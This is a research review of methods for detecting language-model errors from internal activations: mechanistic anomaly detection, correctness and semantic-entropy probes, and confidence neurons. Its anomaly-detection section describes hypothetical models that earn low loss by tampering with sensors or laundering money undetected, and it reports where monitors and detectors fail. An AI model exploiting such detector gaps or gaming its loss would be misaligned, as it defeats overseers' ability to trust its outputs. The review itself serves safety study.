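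However, the developer has to suspect that the background matters before designing this test. If 30 yes-or-no attributes of a photograph might matter, checking each one separately takes 30 sets of photographs, but checking every combination takes about a billion. Looking inside the network could reduce the number of attributes to check, and a behavioural test could then confirm the result. The example shows that knowing the mechanism can be enough to predict a failure, but not that it is necessary.

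Incomplete explanations are a more serious problem, especially for rare failures. An explanation that accounts for a network's answers on 99% of inputs places no limit on how often the network fails on the other 1%, so it can't show that the overall failure rate is as low as one in a million. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and think the best division depends on what it will be used for. An explanation good enough for changing a model's tone might omit the computations that cause its mistakes.

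A developer could also train a detector to predict errors from activations without understanding them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen for their meaning usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If labelled examples represent the inputs a network will encounter, understanding the activations may add little.

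But a trained detector can rely on a shortcut too. In the original cow and camel test, a tree hid the animal in every photograph that the networks got wrong. A detector trained on those errors might learn to flag hidden animals. If it did, it would catch only 1 in 50 of the background network's errors in the park.

### Answers produced for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use the reason behind an answer without requiring people to understand it. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what a model knows but may not report.)

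Christiano imagines a network that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In all the training examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is really there. For a new case, the network again predicts that the diamond will appear, but this time because a thief will replace it with a fake. The predicted images look normal, so someone checking them would not notice the theft. He proposes finding the mechanism that normally produces the prediction "the diamond appears", and raising an alarm when a different mechanism produces the same prediction.

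Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano's version looks for unusual processing. For example, if an image classifier normally uses an animal's shape but relies on the background when a tree is in the way, his version might flag the change. If a network always relies on the background, his version probably would not flag its answer for a camel on grass, because the network used the same unreliable mechanism in the test.

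A prediction can also have several normal causes. Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the training cases in which the diamond appears, and the developers are confident that tampering accounts for no more than 1%. Christiano suggests considering every set of mechanisms that explains at least 99% of these cases. Every such set must include the mechanisms responsible for 90% and 9.5%, so a new prediction from either of them raises no alarm. Some sets can omit the mechanism responsible for 0.5%, so a prediction from it raises an alarm even if that mechanism is harmless.

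False alarms would be a bigger problem for new solutions. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training examples, the detector might flag a clever defence against a thief just as it would flag tampering. Christiano suggests using several sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and looking for the earliest common cause of their readings. That cause would be the diamond being safe after a successful defence, but not after tampering.

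### A formal version

Christiano and colleagues later described the idea using a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm G that estimates a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π, which don't have to prove the answer. For example, suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning all twenty gives the exact sum of 78.

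For a network M with loss L, the method has three steps:

1. Find arguments Π that explain why the average training loss is low, so that G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π) is low. Without arguments, G should expect a high loss, as if the weights were random.
2. Take a new input x* on which the measured loss is also low.
3. Compute G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π). If this estimate is high, the arguments that explain the network's success in training don't explain its success here, so flag the input.

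For instance, a financial assistant might achieve a low loss in training by investing sensibly, and a low loss on a new input by laundering money in a way the loss function does not detect.

Christiano and colleagues hope the arguments will avoid two limits of existing methods. Interpretability depends on concepts that people can understand, but these arguments could be useful even if they were too complicated for a person to follow. They could also be much shorter than a proof, which would help because a large network may have no short proof of the property that matters.

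But nobody has built a suitable estimator. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to define how an estimator should combine arguments, and found none satisfactory. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly paused this work while it studies why networks achieve low loss.

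### Experiments with Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tested simpler detection methods on language models they had trained to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice, but to use a rule that was only sometimes right when it contained the name Bob. The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions, then had to distinguish hard Alice questions from hard Bob questions. In the group's original experiments, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*.

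That test was too easy, because a detector could succeed just by recognising the name Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names instead. The detectors learned from questions with four of the Alice-like names and were tested only on names they had not seen.

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector. A simple one measured how far a new question's activations were from the average for trusted questions, allowing for normal variation:

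distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations. With a single activation, this is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. Other detectors applied a version of the same formula to sparse autoencoder features, or used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the answer. The table shows average AUROCs.

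| What the detector used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Estimated effects of attention heads | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.73 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test questions also available | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The detector in the last row used a more elaborate score that also takes into account directions in which the test activations vary unusually. It had an AUROC of 0.93 for Mistral even on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so the answer alone could not have separated those cases. But the detector may have responded to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to its use of the faulty rule.

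The detectors' performance varied greatly by subject. For Llama, they averaged 0.93 on addition but 0.49 on whether a city's population exceeded a given number, where the best detector scored 0.58. For Mistral, they averaged 0.91 on the population questions. On whether a text was positive, they averaged 0.53 for Llama and 0.49 for Mistral. Both models had learned to answer differently for Bob on these tasks, so there was a difference to detect. Llama had not learned this on three other sets of questions, which lowered its averages in the table.

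EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes much of this variation to the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob questions, relative to the activations' overall spread. These averages were closer together in Llama. A model can therefore follow a faulty rule without these detectors flagging its activations as unusual.

The more mechanistic methods did not solve this problem. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Scores from sparse autoencoder features were almost perfectly correlated with scores from raw activations (r = 0.99), so the features added very little. When used to detect images altered to fool a classifier, activation distances had an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier but were no better than chance for one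 trained to resist such images.

Even a fairly good detector would produce many false alarms if unusual answers were rare. Suppose it flags 90% of unusual answers and 10% of ordinary ones. If 10 answers in 1,000 are unusual, it would flag 9 unusual answers and 99 ordinary ones.

These experiments do not test Christiano's proposal directly, because none of the detectors used an explanation of why the model normally succeeds. Most measured how unusual the model's activations or the estimated effects of its components were. EleutherAI has given the work a lower priority and may return to it if someone finds a substantially new approach.

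## Do a model's internal activations reveal errors that its answers do not?

Training a probe on a model's past mistakes is a more direct approach than looking for unusual processing. The probe uses the activations behind an answer to estimate the probability that it is right. If these estimates are better than those from the model's outputs, the activations contain usable information about errors that is missing from the outputs.

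### Building a correctness probe

Most correctness probes come from the same steps:

1. Ask the model a few thousand questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token of the answer, and store the activations a found there.
3. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·a + v), by finding the weights w and offset v that minimise log loss on the marked answers.
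4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on a second set of questions.
5. Measure AUROC and calibration on a third set of questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose the activation vector a has only two numbers, and training gives w = (2, −1) and v = −0.5. An answer with activations (1.2, 0.4) gets a score of 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe estimates a σ(1.5) = 82% chance that it is right. In a model with 8 billion weights, the vector typically has about 4,000 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit a few thousand answers by chance, so only the third set shows whether it has learned anything. The model computes the activations anyway, so using the probe takes almost no extra computation.

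*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones, using a model's activations as it read or generated them. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers in each of two models with about 7 billion weights, and always tested it on a topic left out of training. The title overstates what such an experiment can show, because true and false sentences can produce different activations even when the model isn't lying. To lie, the model would need to have the truth available and say something else.

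### The token that carries the signal

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using ten datasets. They found that how well activations reveal errors depends heavily on which token they are taken from. If a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, the most useful activations are those at "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. The signal of correctness was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again slightly at the end of the response.

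The table shows AUROCs for two of the models. The first two rows use only outputs.

| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token generated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
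| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer beat the best output-based method by 0.04 to 0.21. The probe at the end of the question scored 0.72–0.77. The model hadn't started its answer at that point, so this probe can't have detected a mistake in it and must have picked up how likely the model was to get that question right.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made little difference to accuracy when the model was mostly right. When the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, or split between a right answer and a wrong one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer internally and still keep giving a wrong one.

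This is good evidence that right and wrong answers to the same question produce different internal activations. It is weaker evidence that the model "knows" the right answer, because the probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and the model did not have those marks when it answered. The probe can also find the right answer only if it is among the 30 samples.

### Probes that need no marked answers

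In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers are spread over different meanings. For each training question, they generate one answer with little randomness and store the model's activations. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low". They choose the cut-off that keeps the entropies in each group closest to that group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.8, it falls between 0.2 and 1.5. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored activations, without needing the correct answers.

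Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to each question instead of the usual 5 to 10. It needs none if it reads the last token of the question. Its AUROC for telling high entropy from low was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

Kossen and colleagues also used these probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar datasets, they did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On datasets left out of training, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, including for models with 70 billion weights. They were still less accurate than methods that sample ten answers. Like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model makes every time.

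One experiment tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty or some accidental feature of the questions. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised a model's accuracy on trivia from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no such passages. However, Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe uses a shortcut on a set of biomedical questions. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe could get a high AUROC just by recognising such questions.

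### A forecasting model's stated and internal confidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with stated confidence on questions about future events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, usually receives a question with five news articles. It writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it gave averaged about 50%.

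They trained a probe for every combination of 36 layers, seven end points in the text, and three ways of pooling, or combining the activations of many tokens into one summary. That makes 756 probes. If xᵢ is the list of activations at token i and N is the number of tokens, the three summaries are

mean: (1/N) Σ xᵢ
attention: Σ αᵢxᵢ, with α = softmax(q·x₁, …, q·x_N)
covariance: (1/N) Σ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ

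The values of q, L and R are learned during training. Mean pooling weights all tokens equally, while attention pooling learns which ones to weight most. Covariance pooling records which activations tend to be large on the same token. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the two activations is 0 in the first text and 0.5 in the second.

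Probes discriminated best in layers 19 to 24. Those that read only to the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the signal was present before the model began to reason. Attention and covariance probes discriminated equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident. The covariance probes were much better calibrated, so Sarfati and colleagues chose one at layer 21 that reads to the end of the reasoning. The table compares this probe with the model's stated confidence. The sports and Al Jazeera questions differ in theme and format from the training questions.

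| Questions | Measure | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Main test set | ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sports news | ECE | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera news | ECE | 0.140 | 0.178 |

On the main test set, the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated probabilities did. The probe was better only in calibration. Forecasts the model stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. Isotonic regression on past forecasts is designed to correct such errors, but the comparison used the stated probabilities uncorrected, while the probe was trained on a large set of labelled forecasts. The grid of 756 probes was also scored on the main test set, which may have favoured the chosen probe there.

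Results were stronger for two general-purpose models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had an AUROC of 0.768 and an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.669 and 0.287 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255. Some of the reasoning contained draft answers or probabilities that the probe could read. When those cases were excluded, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though for GLM-4.7-Flash the true advantage might have been zero.

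The fairest comparison was in mathematics, because Sarfati and colleagues also recalibrated the measures they compared with their probes. They trained the probes on one collection of problems and tested them on 580 answers to competition problems. For the standard Qwen3-8B model, the probe had a higher AUROC than the best output-based measure (0.894 versus 0.752) and a much lower ECE (0.083 versus 0.270). For a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still had the higher AUROC (0.929 versus 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 versus 0.143). In mathematics, the activations therefore carried information about errors that the outputs lacked, but a developer who wanted only calibrated confidence estimates could sometimes do without it.

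Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflects what drives its forecasts. Removing a single news article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107. When the researchers inserted a fake article instead, the written reasoning nearly always mentioned it. The model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

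A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, had a forecast that was mostly fixed before it began reasoning. When forced to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. A rule that needs only output probabilities, not a probe, skipped the reasoning when one candidate answer clearly led. It used 30–47% fewer tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

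### When the questions change

A probe is most useful if it still works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the nine other datasets and found that most of the apparent transfer disappeared once they subtracted the score achievable from the logits alone. Their scoring method also inflated the results, because it counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts.

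Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out how fast performance falls as the training data become less like the test data. Their measure discards answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over three short-answer datasets. The probes are versions of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

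| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The probability a model assigns to its whole answer needs no training, so its score doesn't depend on the training data. Across eleven trained methods and two models, only one result beat it on unfamiliar data, by 0.02. For long answers the output probability was useless, but the probes were also close to chance on unfamiliar data. Probes on middle layers did better there than probes on the last layer, and averaging over all the answer's tokens worked better than using one. These choices made much less difference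 on familiar data, which most researchers would have used to make them.

The activations still contain information about correctness when the questions change, but they relate to correctness differently, so the old weights w no longer fit. Stacey and colleagues found that a new probe trained on the new data could still work well. For short answers, they suggest relying on the probe for familiar inputs and shifting towards the output probability as inputs get further from the training data. This almost always beat earlier ways of combining the two, although under larger shifts it did no better than the output probability alone.

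Narrower shifts can be less damaging. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. In all six models, a probe trained once still predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed together, it did so in five.

How well a probe design transfers to new datasets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on the datasets they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. Probes for a Gemma model and a Qwen model lost their entire advantage on other datasets.

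### Errors that look like recall

Some errors are hard to detect even on familiar questions. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association to say correctly that he worked there, or wrongly that he was born there. If the model has learned nothing about a person, it may guess a city, which involves different processing.

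Cheang and colleagues separated the two sorts of error by blocking the model's attention to the tokens that name the person or thing in question. If this changed the output more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as associated. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a probe on the last token distinguished the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. For a Mistral model, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63.

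Associated errors and right answers are similar partly because of how they were classified, since both depend on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that changing activations at other points affected the two in similar ways. The probe did pick up some signal for associated errors. In the Llama model, its AUROC on them was 0.69, compared with 0.49 for the answer's probability, which is a real improvement, though too small to rely on.

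Only 16% of the Llama model's errors were associated errors, so a test that pools all errors mostly measures detection of the easy kind. Associated errors matter more in practice than their 16% share would lead one to expect, because they are concentrated on well-known subjects: they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

Orgad and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained probes to recognise questions to which a model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, and got AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that draw more than ten different answers, but sampling already exposes those errors. Probes therefore help least with repeated errors, which semantic entropy also misses.

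### Present, used or understood

Like any probe, a correctness probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it or that anyone understands it. Predicting how the probe will perform on different kinds of questions requires knowing what it detects.

A probe trained to detect whether a model's answer is correct may instead detect the model's own judgment of that answer. Lu (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that the two usually agree, and therefore looked at cases where they conflict. Standard methods often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. Lu also found that transfer to a new task is not enough to show that a probe tracks correctness, since a signal of self-judgment can transfer too.

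The natural remedy is to choose activations that affect the model's behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report that features with a distinctive causal role gave the most robust predictions of correctness on unfamiliar inputs. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried this on two models, with about 30 and 20 billion weights, that judged whether their own programs were correct. They searched for six directions in the activations that control the verdict, so that copying the values along these directions from one run into another makes the second run give the first run's verdict. They then trained a probe on those six values alone.

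The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether a verdict is right. In the "new benchmark" column, the programs come from practical tasks instead of programming contests.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | Qwen3-Coder, new benchmark | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
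| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on the six directions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal directions made the probe more robust to a new programming language. The small number of directions does not fully explain this, since six random ones gave 0.48–0.61. The advantage did not extend to gpt-oss or to the new benchmark. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six values changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on those values did no better than one on random directions. Activations can therefore control a verdict without indicating whether it is right.

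Most of the benefit for Qwen3-Coder came from recognising problems on which its verdicts are unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods had AUROCs of about 0.62. A developer could use such a probe to decide which problems need proper testing, but it would help much less in choosing between two programs for the same problem.

Interpretable features have not helped much either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data. Adding the feature-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions and brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare.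 On eight tasks with shifted inputs, where the features might have been expected to help most, ordinary logistic regression generalised better.

These tasks involved properties of text, not models' errors, so they test the usefulness of interpretable features only indirectly. In one follow-up, the features' descriptions helped somewhat. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", a language model ranked eight features by their descriptions, putting one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task.

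## By what internal steps does a language model arrive at its confidence?

A probe can't show which activations a model uses, so researchers look for the steps behind its confidence by changing activations. They then measure the effect on the token probabilities, on whether the model answers or declines, and on the confidence it states when asked.

### Widening or narrowing the token probabilities

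Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model subtracts the average of this list and divides by its standard deviation, a step known as layer normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a matrix W, the unembedding matrix, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If x is the final list with its average already subtracted, then, leaving out constants,

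logits = W x / |x|

where |x| is the length of x.

Most neurons in the last layer add something to x that W turns into higher or lower logits for particular tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied an unusual group called entropy neurons, which mainly make x longer (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). This shrinks all the logits together, so the probabilities spread out while the tokens' ranking stays almost the same.

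Suppose x has a length of 3 and produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length √27 ≈ 5.2 at right angles to x, in a direction that W maps to almost zero. The new length is √(9 + 27) = 6, so the logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would do the same, but a developer sets T once, while the neuron's effect varies from token to token.

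GPT-2 Small, an early language model, computes logits for 50,257 tokens from a residual stream of 768 numbers. About a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. These neurons also have unusually large output weights, which weight decay would normally shrink, so they probably do something useful.

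To test how these neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in five families of models with up to 7 billion weights.

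One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The effect is especially clear in repeated text, where a model can copy what came before and so becomes very confident. Researchers gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, entropy in the second pass fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Switching off three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level.

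The same paper describes token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards these overall frequencies. If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding a tenth of each token's log frequency to its logit multiplies the odds in favour of the common token by 100^0.1 ≈ 1.6.

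One such neuron, in a Pythia model with 410 million weights, promoted rare tokens and suppressed common ones. This moved predictions towards the overall token frequencies because the model was, on average, predicting common tokens more often than their frequency justified.

Both kinds of neuron act in the last layer, so they don't explain how earlier layers identify a doubtful prediction. They regulate the model's confidence in the next token, and that confidence may depend more on wording than on facts.

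### Recognising what the model knows

A model has good reason for doubt if it has learned nothing about the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that detect this in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature then received a score:

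separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find features that detect unknown names, the researchers instead subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name and kept the top ones, since these work for every kind.

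The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and made-up titles such as "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were more active and those for known names were less active.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, and strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

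The added directions were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so these tests show the features' effects at extreme strengths, which may differ from their effects in normal use. The researchers avoided this problem in another test by altering the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. The model then declined much less often. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-weight Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

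The features seem to work partly by controlling recall. In Gemma, certain attention heads in later layers copy facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have adapted an existing mechanism for recognising names to decline questions.

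*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that make the model decline to answer are on by default, and features for known names switch them off. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when the model recognizes a name and this switches off the refusal, even though the model doesn't know the answer.

Suppose that by default "I don't know" has a logit 3 higher than that of any answer, and that recognising a name lowers it by 5. The model then declines to answer questions about names it doesn't recognise. For a name it does recognise, some answer beats "I don't know" by 2, even if the model hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, a scientist's name may appear thousands of times in the training data without her birthplace. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors resembling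 recall are concentrated on well-known subjects.

Recognising a name is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differ between right and wrong answers. The best one in a small Gemma chat model separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began its answer. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

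### Do answers and confidence come from the same components?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that produce its answers also produce its uncertainty. They used eight models with 2 to 13 billion weights and five datasets that mostly require recalling facts. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on last-layer activations to predict the share that were right.

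In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View" in a question about who owns it. They then restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time. If answers and confidence depend on the same places, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

(m_restored − m_blank) / (m_original − m_blank) = (p_restored − p_blank) / (p_original − p_blank)

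where m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's estimate. For example, if blanking lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and a restoration brings p halfway back, m should return to 0.5. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m in most cases.

Another experiment switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. The effect on the probe predicted the effect on accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variance.

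Teplica and colleagues conclude that models use mostly the same components for both. In one exception, restoring the word "Google" in the question above raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google".

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The probe reads the same last-layer activations from which the model produces its answer, so damage to an earlier layer can spoil both the probe's estimate and the answer even if they share no specific computation. A single layer can also contain many separate computations. And because the researchers trained the probe themselves, the experiments can't show how a model arrives at the confidence it states.

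### Worked out on request, or stored in advance?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied stated confidence directly, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt ended with a colon, and the model wrote its rating immediately after.

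The model might compute its confidence only on request, using the question and answer when it reaches the final colon. Or it might compute its confidence automatically as it finishes the answer, store it, and retrieve it when it has to give a rating.

The line break after the answer is a good place to test this. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If the model computes its confidence only on request, those activations should contain no confidence signal to change. The design has a weakness, because the prompt began by telling the model it would see its own earlier answer, which might have led it to do some evaluation before the request.

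The researchers first steered the model using a direction computed from its activations. They took the average activations for the 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the direction reflects confidence and not correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

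The patching experiment started with answers that the model had rated highly. Replacing an answer's tokens with averages over other answers reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If confidence had fallen from 85% to 5%, for example, this would raise it to about 24%. Restoring the token after the line break recovered none of the lost confidence. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from those activations.

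The activations at the line break might still represent the answer itself rather than the model's confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues copied line-break activations from one question to another, matching the questions and answers for length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Copying between answers with similar confidence, a control for the disruption caused by copying itself, changed the ratings less. The effect was strongest in layer 26.

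Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens and counted how often the rating changed. The table gives approximate results for the full prompt and for a short one that asked only for a number from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | From the final colon to the question and answer | 10% |
| Full | From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
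| Full | From all later tokens to the answer's last token | 50% |
| Full | The same, except that the line break can still read that token | 20% |
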